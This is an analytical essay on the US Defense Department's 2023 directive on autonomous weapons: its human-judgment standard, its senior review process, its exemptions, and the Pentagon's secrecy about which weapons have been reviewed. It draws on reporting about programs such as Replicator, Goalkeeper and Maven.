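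The two camps also disagree about responsibility. The United States maintains that people are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose, since machines "are not intervening moral agents". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) replies that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key part of that control. The American position is sound on who is formally responsible. But it is hard to blame a commander for a strike that no one in the same position could have foreseen, and the directive's requirement that commanders and operators understand a weapon's limitations seems to reflect this.

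Neither phrase has become treaty law. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2026) reports that more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control at the experts' March 2026 session, while the US delegation refused that term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of some binding instrument by November. After Russia rejected the word "negotiate", that month's review conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal status unsettled. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says both countries weakened the text.

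### One mission under each standard

Suppose a commander has good intelligence that enemy tanks are hiding in a three-by-four-kilometer wood, and that the people who lived nearby have left. The commander releases one munition, which will search the wood for 40 minutes, attack the first tank it recognizes as a certain model, and destroy itself if it finds none. Nobody watches through its camera or approves the strike.

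This mission does not meet a requirement for manual control. It meets a human-in-the-loop rule if a human decision to launch is enough, but not if a human must choose each individual target.

The mission could well be acceptable under the directive's standard, because a person has decided where, when and why to use force and against what, and has some basis for expecting a lawful result. The closest case in the 2018 paper is a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, which the paper compares to artillery fired at an area that is itself a military objective. The wood is a harder case because the whole wood may not be a lawful target. If it isn't, the commander is relying on the munition to tell a tank from a tractor, and needs some knowledge of how often it gets this wrong to make an informed judgment.

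The mission also comes close to satisfying the UN draft because it has a defined target type, area and duration, a single attack, and self-destruction at the end. Human Rights Watch would probably still ask whether the commander could predict and explain the weapon's behavior, but it distinguishes weapons that target equipment from those that target people. For this mission, judgment and meaningful control seem to require much the same things.

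Human Rights Watch's position and the directive differ once the commander tells the munition to look for armed people instead of tanks. Human Rights Watch would prohibit that weapon outright, whereas the directive would allow it if senior officials approved. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a swarm of ten drones reportedly killed at least two combatants in a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and that the people who launch the drones know "everything will be dead" in the area they picked.

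A person chose that area, so some human judgment preceded the attack. Whether that level of judgment was appropriate would depend on what the person knew about who was in the field and who might enter it. If the drones would have attacked a medic or a surrendering soldier as readily as a fighter, choosing the area was the only point when anyone could have protected them.

### The duties that give the standard content

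The directive attaches more concrete duties to the phrase. In principle, an outsider with access to manuals, demonstrations or budget documents could check parts of them, though the Pentagon may not release all of that material. Checking the rest would require test data that the Pentagon withholds.

| Duty | What an outsider could check in principle | What depends on withheld data |
|---|---|---|
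| Complete engagements within a time and area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions | Whether crews can set a time limit and a boundary | How often the weapon strays, for example under jamming |
| End the engagement, or get more input from an operator, if the weapon cannot keep to those limits | Whether it has a data link or an automatic shutdown | Whether it reliably detects that it has a problem |
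| Give trained operators an understandable interface | Whether the display shows the weapon's status and separates its tasks from the operator's | How many mistakes operators make under pressure |
| Train operators and review the training periodically | Whether courses and written doctrine exist | Whether graduates understand the weapon's limitations |
| Test the weapon realistically, including against enemy countermeasures | Whether test offices have staff and money | The results |

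The 2012 text required only a limit on time, and the 2023 text added the limit on area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography, but the text sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometers. A munition that searches a whole province for two days could satisfy this particular duty if the commander intended it to do so.

Engagements have a time limit because the facts can change after launch. The 2018 paper points out that even an attack on an authorized target can be an unintended engagement, for example if the two sides agree on a cease-fire between the authorization and the strike. A munition that reaches its limit can either end the engagement or consult an operator, but if it has lost radio contact, it can only end the engagement. It also has to detect that it has reached the limit. A clock may be enough for the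 time limit, but if the enemy has jammed the munition's navigation, it may not detect that it has left the wood.

The interface must include clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but operators need not be able to recall every weapon after launch. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that nobody can overrule in flight. He thinks it involves enough human judgment because a commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The UN draft similarly accepts self-destruction in place of a way for people to deactivate the weapon.

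Testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior the weapon's designers did not expect, and the services must test again after later changes. The 2012 directive required these measures to "ensure" that a weapon worked as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The test results are not public, but some information about testing resources is. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. The directive relies on that office to evaluate whether the weapons it oversees have passed realistic tests, so the proposed cut is a reason to doubt how thorough those evaluations could be.

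### Whether anyone could breach the standard

One could argue that the phrase restrains nobody, because the directive requires an appropriate level of judgment without stating one, and the Pentagon itself decides what is appropriate. It can therefore approve whatever level a weapon allows, so no weapon it wants will ever fall short. Critics have made most of this argument. Human Rights Watch complains that the phrase is vague, as does Klare (2023) in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, an article for the Arms Control Association, but neither concludes that it restrains nobody.

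Klare notes that both versions of the directive leave "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, and that the phrase has nonetheless allowed senior officials to insist for years that the United States is not building "killer robots". Because the standard is undefined, it is poor support for that assurance.

Human Rights Watch also finds it unclear who will determine the appropriate level. Providence answers that the directive does not define the phrase but does name the decision-makers, since three senior officials must make the determination before development and again before fielding. This is right for weapons that need senior review, but semi-autonomous and exempt weapons go through the ordinary acquisition process, so the answer is less clear for most of the arsenal. In either case, the people who decide work for the department that wants the weapon, and naming them does not give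 them a criterion for what is appropriate.

The argument that no weapon could fail the standard goes too far. A weapon that started attacking without anyone having decided to use force would allow no human judgment, which could not be "appropriate" on any reading. Horowitz explains the standard as requiring an *informed* human decision before the use of force. On that reading, a weapon would also fail if its commander could not anticipate its behavior, and perhaps if it showed its operator nothing except a button marked "approve". Still, the standard is low enough that few serious weapons programs would come close to failing it.

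Defenders of the phrase reply that any fixed minimum would fit some weapons badly. If an operator had to approve every target, a ship's crew could not use the Phalanx in automatic mode against more missiles than they could track. If an operator had to be able to call off every attack, the rule would prohibit existing homing missiles that cannot be recalled. A minimum low enough for all these weapons might require only that a person decide to launch, which would add almost nothing. This is a good argument against a single minimum for every weapon.

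They can also say that the surrounding duties constrain weapons whatever "appropriate" means. For example, a munition that flies past its boundary and keeps attacking violates the directive. Even Human Rights Watch grants that several of the requirements, if properly applied, could help ensure some human involvement. But the duties also contain elastic terms, including "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of risk. Klare reads the 2023 text as a road map that lets designers secure approval by methodically checking off its requirements. The directive does have the Pentagon's research chief oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected to help settle how safe a weapon must be. The text contains no such thresholds, and they would in any case apply to the machine's performance, not the quality of a person's judgment.

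Experience in Gaza shows how cursory human judgment can become. The Lieber Institute article recounts reports that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, and often acted as little more than a rubber stamp. Lavender is targeting software, not a weapon, and Israeli rules differ from American ones. The case is evidence against flexible standards, but equally against merely requiring a person to approve each target, because people did approve those targets. Requiring a minimum amount of time or information for each decision would have addressed the problem more directly.

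The article therefore recommends minimum review protocols and tiered control requirements for high-risk functions. A tiered rule could add no requirements for the Phalanx but still require, for example, recent intelligence about civilians before a unit releases a munition that searches for targets near a town. The Pentagon already decides which weapons need senior review based on whether they defend or attack, whether they target equipment or people, and whether an operator supervises them. This weakens the argument that weapons differ too much for the directive to set any minimum.

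## How senior review works, step by step

Senior review comes on top of the Pentagon's ordinary process for developing and buying weapons, which includes testing, legal review and management oversight for every weapon. The rules for senior review are in paragraphs 1.2.c and 1.2.d and Section 4 of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive. Section 4 lists what the officials verify and includes a flow chart.

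### The two approvals

Three officials must approve a system before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two decide again. In 2012, one group of three officials decided at both stages. The Pentagon split one of their offices in two in 2018, and Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, explains that the new text divides that office's duties between its successors.

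All three officials have to approve, so any one of them can block a weapon. The directive sets no deadline for their decision and no procedure for settling a disagreement. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, when a program enters full engineering development. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the phase of maturing the technology and reducing risk. Earlier work needs no senior approval. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which includes laboratory research and field experiments. In early 2023, the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships were still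 at that stage. A military service can therefore spend years building and testing a weapon before the three officials have to consider it.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use or using it operationally, however the Pentagon acquired it. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments but expressly includes prototypes. The Army therefore could not avoid the second review by sending a few munitions to a unit at war and calling them a demonstration. The 2012 version of the directive did not define "fielding" or "formal development".

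A weapon that the department will develop and then field needs both reviews. A finished weapon that the department buys from a company seems to need only the review before fielding, though the text doesn't state this explicitly.

### What the officials verify

The officials verify seven points at each stage. The points mostly concern designs and plans before formal development, and concern the finished weapon and the people who will use it before fielding.

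| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment in the way planners expect to use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow this judgment, as well as careful and lawful use |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, or else the weapon stops or consults an operator | No separate item |
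| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use, including the targeting logic, account for this risk | No separate item |
| Failures and interference | The design minimizes failures, including through safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity | These protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
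| Training and doctrine | No separate item | Both are adequate, and operators and commanders use them to understand the weapon's limitations |
| Interface | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI ethical principles and responsible AI strategy | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
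| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The item on non-targets was new in 2023. Scharre calls it an important addition because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. Neither this item nor the one on time and area has a counterpart on the fielding list. The limits on time and area still apply to the finished weapon through the directive's general testing duties. But the officials who approve fielding have no separate duty to verify that a munition can distinguish tanks from tractors as well as its designers promised. They would have to look for that in the test results.

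The testing item sets no minimum score, so if a munition misidentifies one vehicle in fifty, the officials have to decide whether that is good enough.

### The four exemptions

Some weapons do not need senior review because of how the Pentagon intends to use them. The Department of Defense exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, such as ships, or staffed installations by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave little time to react or that could overwhelm the defense by their numbers
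- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a radar jammer

All exempt weapons except semi-autonomous ones must be for use against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary acquisition approval, testing and legal review.

A Phalanx gun on a destroyer is an autonomous weapon because it has an automatic mode. It is exempt from senior review because sailors can stop it, its targets are missiles, and it defends a crewed ship against attacks that require a quick response. It would need senior review if the Navy planned to have it fire automatically at people or removed the sailors' ability to stop it.

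Now suppose the Navy puts the same gun on an uncrewed vessel. Under the 2012 text, which had only three exemptions, the gun would have needed senior approval. Scharre explains that people then had to be in the same place as a supervised autonomous weapon, where they could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Under the 2023 text, the gun is exempt if an operator supervises it remotely.

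Scharre also points out that this exemption omits the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. The destroyer's gun would probably need senior review if the Navy intended it to automatically attack enemy patrol boats that approach slowly enough to give the crew 20 minutes to decide what to do. The same gun on the uncrewed vessel would seem to be exempt, since a patrol boat counts as equipment even with sailors aboard. It is odd that the uncrewed vessel has the looser rule. A malfunctioning gun there wouldn't endanger a crew on board, but it could still hit a fishing boat.

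Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work" in this exemption. Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. In his example, a robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and it could fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them, even though tanks usually have people inside. The supervision requirement limits this somewhat, because an operator must be able to stop the cannon. The exemption also depends on the intended use, so it should not cover a robot that the Army sends to look for tanks. But the text doesn't define "defending", so a program office could describe a lot of fighting as defense.

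The exemption for installations now includes "networked defense", in which the weapon may be far from both the base it protects and its supervisor. Breaking Defense points out that if the network fails, the weapon can still fire even though the supervisor cannot see what is happening or give orders. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but the weapon could also fire in error and kill people, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. A temporary loss of contact probably would not end the exemption, because the operator-supervised category depends on a weapon's design.

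Human Rights Watch accepted that an exception for intercepting urgent attacks may be legitimate. It objected that the directive distinguishes weapons that target equipment from those that target people mainly by loosening the rules for the former.

### The record of an exemption

The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires officials to document, at both stages, why a weapon is exempt from senior review. Scharre compares the new requirement to a box on a form. He writes that before 2023, a weapon could move through the acquisition system without anyone having to ask whether it needed senior review.

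The directive does not specify who decides that a weapon is exempt, and Human Rights Watch asked for more clarity about this. The services are responsible for submitting weapons that need approval, so the decision probably starts with the office that runs the program. That office doesn't have to send its reasoning to the three approvers. If it wrongly classified an autonomous munition as semi-autonomous, it could record the wrong classification and proceed without any of them knowing. There may be informal checks, since an unnamed official told civil society groups in January 2023 that "we are constantly having conversations" about how weapons fall under the directive.

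The directive does not give anyone outside the department access to this document. Congress has since required a separate annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### When a modified weapon needs a new review

A modified version of an approved weapon must go through both stages of senior review again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Scharre calls this rule "a particularly consequential addition" to the 2023 text.

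Suppose the officials have approved a munition that searches for and attacks one model of tank in open desert. A version with a new paint scheme would not need another review, but a version for use in cities probably would, because the environment is different. A version that also attacks supply trucks might need one too.

Software updates are harder to judge. If engineers retrain the munition's image recognition on pictures of the same tank covered in snow, they have changed the algorithm, but the update needs a new review only if the new version differs "substantially" from the old one, and the directive gives no measure of this. The need for a new review also depends on how broadly officials worded the original approval, which gives a program office a reason to ask for broad wording. Engineers have to test the change even if it does not need a new review.

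This rule may conflict with another part of the directive. Before fielding, officials verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. But a new kind of enemy decoy may require a change within days, and if that change is substantial, the new version needs two more approvals from senior officials. Formal development is also a stage designed for whole programs, so it is unclear when it would begin for a software patch.

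The rule also covers existing weapons that gain autonomous functions. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, explains that such an update requires senior review even if the weapon has been in use for years, unless an exemption applies. Human Rights Watch suggested that the revised rules could answer the criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because they began as unarmed surveillance aircraft, but the rules do so only partly. A drone whose crew selects every target is semi-autonomous, so adding missiles to it still would not lead to senior review.

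### The working group

The 2023 directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to help the three officials with their reviews. The policy under secretary supervises the group, appoints its chair and approves its charter. Its members represent:

- the under secretaries for policy, acquisition and research
- the Pentagon's general counsel
- the Chief Digital and AI Officer
- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation
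- three directorates of the Joint Staff, which are responsible for strategy, for communications and cyber matters, and for force structure and resources
- the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs

The group's job is to "put the paper package together" so that senior leaders have the information they need, Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023). It does not decide whether to approve a weapon. When a military service, Special Operations Command or a defense agency asks, the group also advises on whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems might come up. Scharre considers this useful because the 2012 text did not make clear whom to ask or how to start a review. Kallenborn also thought the group seemed useful, given how technical the issues are, but said much depends on who sits on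 it.

All members of the group must be full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, or service members on active duty. This excludes contractors, which keeps companies that sell weapons from advising on their approval. It also excludes academics, arms control groups and independent engineers. Federal law generally requires advisory committees with outside members to hold open meetings, but it exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The membership rule therefore probably also helps keep the group's meetings closed.

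### Whether the revision made approval easier

Several experts told Breaking Defense in February 2023 that the revision would make approval easier to obtain. Klare thought it was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", who could now see which steps to take and which criteria to meet. Scharre said it set up the mechanics for reviews. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it was "not a policy of self-restraint."

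Kahn writes that some leaders in the department had interpreted the 2012 review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems at all. If that belief stopped people from proposing weapons, a clearer explanation of the review could bring more proposals even if the criteria stayed the same.

The Pentagon described the revision as a safeguard. Horowitz called the working group "part of what we view as good governance" and said the approval requirements had not changed, according to Breaking Defense. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon made every change to answer questions it had received about the original. Hicks said the update would keep the department at the forefront of both safety and deploying new systems.

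Klare is right that the flow chart and the working group make it easier to apply for approval, but this does not show that the officials approve weapons more readily. The 2023 text gives them more to verify, including the risk to non-targets, and Klare grants that adding the AI ethical principles made the requirements stricter in some sense. The exemptions are the clearest loosening, because a gun on an uncrewed vessel no longer needs the officials' approval.

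### An anti-tank munition from proposal to fielding

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition that flies to an area, searches it for up to 40 minutes and attacks any tank of a specific enemy model. Engineers first build prototypes and fly them at a test range. The Army can fund this work without senior review. Budget documents or a company's press release may mention the project, but the directive does not require anyone to announce it.

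Before formal development, the program office must determine whether the munition needs senior review, and can use the flow chart to do so. No earlier approval covers the munition. It is not semi-autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. It does not defend a ship, a base or an uncrewed vehicle, and it is lethal. It therefore needs senior review. If unsure, the program office can ask the working group for advice. The directive does not require anyone to publish the advice or the conclusion.

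The Army could avoid the review by changing its plan. If an operator will always select each tank on a screen before the munition attacks, and the Army does not intend to use any autonomous mode, the munition is semi-autonomous. The program office would then document the exemption and keep the document inside the department.

If the Army keeps its original plan, it sends a request for approval of the munition to the policy under secretary's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The working group helps assemble the file. The Army also needs a preliminary legal review, coordinated with the Pentagon's general counsel. No one has to tell the public that the Army has applied.

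The policy and research under secretaries and the Vice Chairman then decide whether formal development may begin. They would need to know what the munition does when its 40 minutes run out, how its software avoids mistaking a tractor for a tank, and whether the planned tests include decoys and jamming. If all three approve, the program continues under the ordinary acquisition rules; otherwise, the Army may not develop the munition. The directive does not provide for publishing the decision.

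The Army then develops and tests the munition. If it decides to add mobile artillery to the target list, it must judge whether the change goes beyond what the officials approved. If so, the new version needs its own approval before formal development. The test results go to officials inside the department.

Before any unit receives the munition for operational use, the under secretaries for policy and acquisition and the Vice Chairman decide whether the Army may field it. Where they earlier had plans, they should now have evidence, such as trials in which crews understood the display, a completed legal review and a demonstration that engineers can correct the software quickly. The directive does not require a public record of this decision either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials seemed to follow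 an unwritten standard of not discussing which weapons had been, were being or would be reviewed.

Once the Army has fielded the munition, combatant commanders decide when to use it, within the limits of its approval. People outside the department might first learn of it from the manufacturer or from wreckage on a battlefield. They would not learn from either source whether the three officials had approved it or the Deputy Secretary had waived their review.

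## What the Pentagon withholds about individual weapons, and why

In March 2019 the Pentagon would still say whether any weapon had needed senior review, but by the fall of 2023 it would not. As of early December 2026, no official statement, leak or budget document naming a reviewed weapon appears to have become public.

### The official record since 2019

In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review." Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or the Deputy Secretary had waived it for any that were. The word "required" would fit equally well if a weapon was still in the laboratory and did not need review yet, or if a program office had decided that its weapon was exempt. Until 2023 nobody had to write down the reasons for an exemption, so the Pentagon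 itself may not have known how many weapons program offices had exempted.

In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, the Congressional Research Service wrote more cautiously that no weapon was "known" to have gone through the review, because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

On 30 January 2023, five days after the new directive took effect, a Pentagon official briefed civil society groups on a conference call. When asked whether any weapon had been reviewed under the 2012 directive, he said he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". Breaking Defense called this a stark contrast to the clarity of 2019. It had not received a reply to its own renewed questions by the time it published.

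That summer Horowitz gave DefenseScoop much the same answer at a technology conference. In August a senior official who worked on autonomy and AI went further, telling DefenseScoop that the department had started the 3000.09 process but that it was hard to discuss "because it's not unclassified". This remark is the closest thing to a disclosure in the record, but it could have meant either that the three approving officials were considering a weapon or only that the working group had begun to meet. It is also the only public hint that classification, and not just habit, kept the department silent.

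In September a spokesperson wrote that the Pentagon could not comment on the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system". When DefenseScoop asked whether official policy was never to confirm that a weapon had gone through review, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no explicit reason. Two months later, Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

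These replies avoid the question that reporters and campaigners were asking. An official can say whether *any* weapon has been reviewed without naming one, as the spokesperson did in 2019. An answer of zero reveals more about each weapon than a higher number would, because readers then know that no weapon in the arsenal has been reviewed and don't have to guess which ones have.

The Pentagon may have stopped answering because the number was no longer zero, and the August remark gives this some support. But officials may instead have stopped while the number was still zero, because they expected to review weapons one day. If they answered only when the number was zero, any later refusal would reveal that it had changed.

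### Programs that the public knows about

The Pentagon may withhold at least four kinds of information about a weapon: the program's existence, the weapon's technical details, its status under senior review, and the internal doctrine for using it. Critics often don't distinguish between these. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains of "minimal transparency" in military AI and objects in a single sentence to the lack of basic information about which types of systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe and effective they are. Information about a system's safety and effectiveness could be much more useful to an enemy than knowing its type.

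Many programs are publicly known. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, which aimed to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years, mainly to keep pace with China. Its successor is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Senator Ruben Gallego's public letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), copies the group's director, Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, at a Special Operations Command address. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who would report directly to senior leaders. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that two months after the proposal, the leaders of an effort called Project Agincourt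 issued guidance with deadlines for the command.

Some of the spending figures are public too. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and similar systems for 2026, according to the Brennan Center. The center also counts at least $75 billion for AI-driven programs since 2016, but that total leaves out secret programs and those in which the role of AI is unclear. Project Maven, which produced the targeting software discussed earlier, has been in the news for years, but its budget is classified and its records are exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, as Saul David notes in a review of a recent book about the project.

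### Two weapons that lost their public names

The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote that book, found two weapons programs that few people had heard of and described them to a former Pentagon official in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. Goalkeeper is a flying drone that launches from the side of a ship. Its developers, who included the Office of Naval Research, first meant it to defend the ship and then tried to turn it into an offensive weapon. Whiplash is a jet ski with weapons and autonomous software. The idea is to use jet skis, which the United States makes in large numbers, because it cannot match China's shipyards.

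Manson reports that rudimentary versions of both went to the war in Ukraine for trials, and that the CIA got Goalkeeper into the region. One jet ski washed up on the Turkish coast, and some people in the Pentagon worried it would expose the effort. Both programs continue, but no longer publicly under those names.

A reader can use the 2023 directive to work out much of how its review rules would apply to Goalkeeper. A version that hunts enemy ships and picks its own targets would need senior review, but one that intercepts missiles aimed at a crewed ship, with a sailor able to stop it, could be exempt. The trial in Ukraine might not have needed review, since tests do not count as fielding and the directive does not cover the CIA. It is unclear from Manson's account whether anyone in the Pentagon considered these questions or what they decided.

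Manson's sources may also have had their own reasons for talking. A review in Lawfare notes that leaders of military projects generally try to control information about their work, and that readers may wonder whether she sometimes received a curated view. When disclosure depends on interviews, officials can describe an ingenious jet ski and leave out a failed test.

### Technical details

Some failures have become public anyway. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones. Engineers had built Maven's algorithms for tasks such as finding tanks in satellite images, and they used a large collection of images of Chinese vessels to adapt them for use on board. The algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw them do it in the summer of 2025. But integrating them with many different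 drones proved hard, and companies preferred their own software. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still made ten false detections in every square kilometer it assessed.

Manson also describes a test in which an autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it. The autonomous boat capsized the towing boat and then turned toward the captain, who was in the water with a rope. The testers stopped and drew up safety procedures.

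It is not obvious which of these facts an enemy could use. Knowing about the tow rope accident would help China very little in defeating a drone boat, but members of the public would want to know about it before accepting that such boats are safe. A list of the angles from which the software fails to recognize a destroyer would be more useful to an enemy, because a captain could use it to keep his ship from being recognized.

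Even the amount of error that planners will tolerate can be sensitive. According to Manson, people expect the Pentagon to accept more risk at sea than in a city. In a war, it might declare a section of ocean hostile, give civilian ships time to leave, and then use algorithms that can detect an object without identifying which ship it is. That would be an example of what the directive calls an acceptable level of risk, and the public knows of it because someone made the argument to a reporter.

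### Review status

Officials will not discuss whether a given weapon has been through the review, but they openly describe some weapons as autonomous. When she discussed Replicator, Hicks cited Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun as examples of autonomy that the department had used for decades.

The public facts about Replicator don't reveal how the directive applied to any particular drone. Outsiders knew who had launched the program, roughly how many drones it was meant to deliver and by when. Hicks said that its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, so some of them may be autonomous weapons and others not. Given what the Pentagon announced, a Replicator drone could be unarmed and outside the directive, semi-autonomous because an operator always picks the target, or exempt for some other reason. It could also have gone through both stages of review or received a waiver.

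### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In late June 2026 Bloomberg reported on internal documents about a revised version of "Joint Targeting", the US military's doctrine for finding, choosing and striking targets. The Pentagon had approved the revision in April without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), an article in a Beninese newspaper, summarizes Bloomberg's report. Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates each action. The revision describes systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

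A Joint Chiefs representative told Bloomberg that the revision had been under way for several years and drew on recent operations and advances in AI. A defense official said the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. President Trump had told *Time* in early April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America.

These assurances are loosely compatible with the new doctrine. If the software detects a missile launcher, opens a file on it and proposes a strike, it has started a step and a person still decides. If the software also chooses the weapon and prepares the order, and the supervisor has half a minute to object, a person is still in charge on paper. Readers would need the doctrine's text, or at least a list of the steps that AI may start, to know which of these the Pentagon has in mind. Manson similarly thinks the promise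 that a human will always decide is not enough without examples of where an algorithm proved reliable and where commanders chose not to rely on it.

The directive mostly does not regulate targeting software, so the rules for that software must come from elsewhere, most naturally from targeting doctrine. The Pentagon could therefore change how much people decide in practice without changing the published directive.

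The military's targeting procedures have sometimes been made public. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a then newly disclosed 230-page manual on how the military should identify and approve targets. The manual warned that carelessness could, in extreme cases, have bad strategic consequences for the United States and its allies. Its disclosure weakens any claim that all targeting rules are too sensitive to release. Releasing the 2026 text might still be harmful, because an enemy might learn something from knowing which steps run automatically and how fast.

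### The case for secrecy

In 2023 the Pentagon gave no reasons for its silence, so anyone who wants to assess that silence has to construct the argument for it. A reasonable argument rests on three premises.

One reason for secrecy is that knowing how a weapon selects targets helps an enemy fool it. If a munition recognizes a tank by the outline of its turret and the heat of its engine, an enemy can put a plywood turret on a warm truck, or hang netting on real tanks to break up the outline. Gallego's letter also raises the possibility that an adversary might deliberately cause an American weapon to hit friendly troops or local civilians, so that the host country restricts US bases or overflight. To do that reliably, the adversary would want to know which features the weapon uses to identify targets.

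The risk that disclosure would help an enemy counter a weapon justifies secrecy about algorithms, sensors, training data and most test results. It is a weaker reason to withhold the review status of a named weapon, though if the Pentagon confirmed that a munition was approved to choose its own targets, an enemy would learn that decoys are worth building and that jamming the radio link may not stop an attack. It does not justify withholding the total number of reviews, because that number alone would not help an enemy counter any weapon.

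The case for secrecy also assumes that a weapon's review status reveals its capability and timing. This is more plausible because the review criteria are public. Approval for fielding would show that officials were satisfied with the weapon's testing and training, and that units might soon have it. A refusal would be just as useful to an enemy, because it would expose a gap. But the Pentagon does not always keep timing secret. It announced Replicator's scale and deadline in advance, presumably in part because weapons cannot deter China unless China knows about them.

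Publishing the number of reviews would reveal much less about timing than naming the weapons reviewed. If the yearly number rose from one to seven, an analyst in Beijing could conclude that American programs were maturing, which the budget already suggests, but not whether the seven were drones, missiles or uncrewed boats.

The strongest argument against publishing a count of reviews is that people can infer withheld information from a partial disclosure. The rule on classifying compilations rests on the same idea. Suppose the press has identified only one autonomous munition close to fielding, and the yearly count of fielding reviews goes from zero to one. Readers could then be fairly sure which weapon was reviewed. The Pentagon had a related problem after 2019, because one clear answer made every later refusal look meaningful.

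The sensitivity of a disclosure therefore depends a good deal on its form.

| What the Pentagon might publish | Help in building decoys | Clues to capability and timing | Risk that readers identify a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reviews since 2012, released after a delay | None | Very slight | Low, unless the total is tiny |
| Reviews in each year, by stage | None | Some, from changes in pace | Moderate when few weapons are candidates |
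| Waivers in each year | None | More, because a waiver implies an urgent military need | Higher during a known conflict |
| The review status of a named weapon | Slight | Considerable | Certain |
| Targeting logic and test results | Great | Great | Certain |

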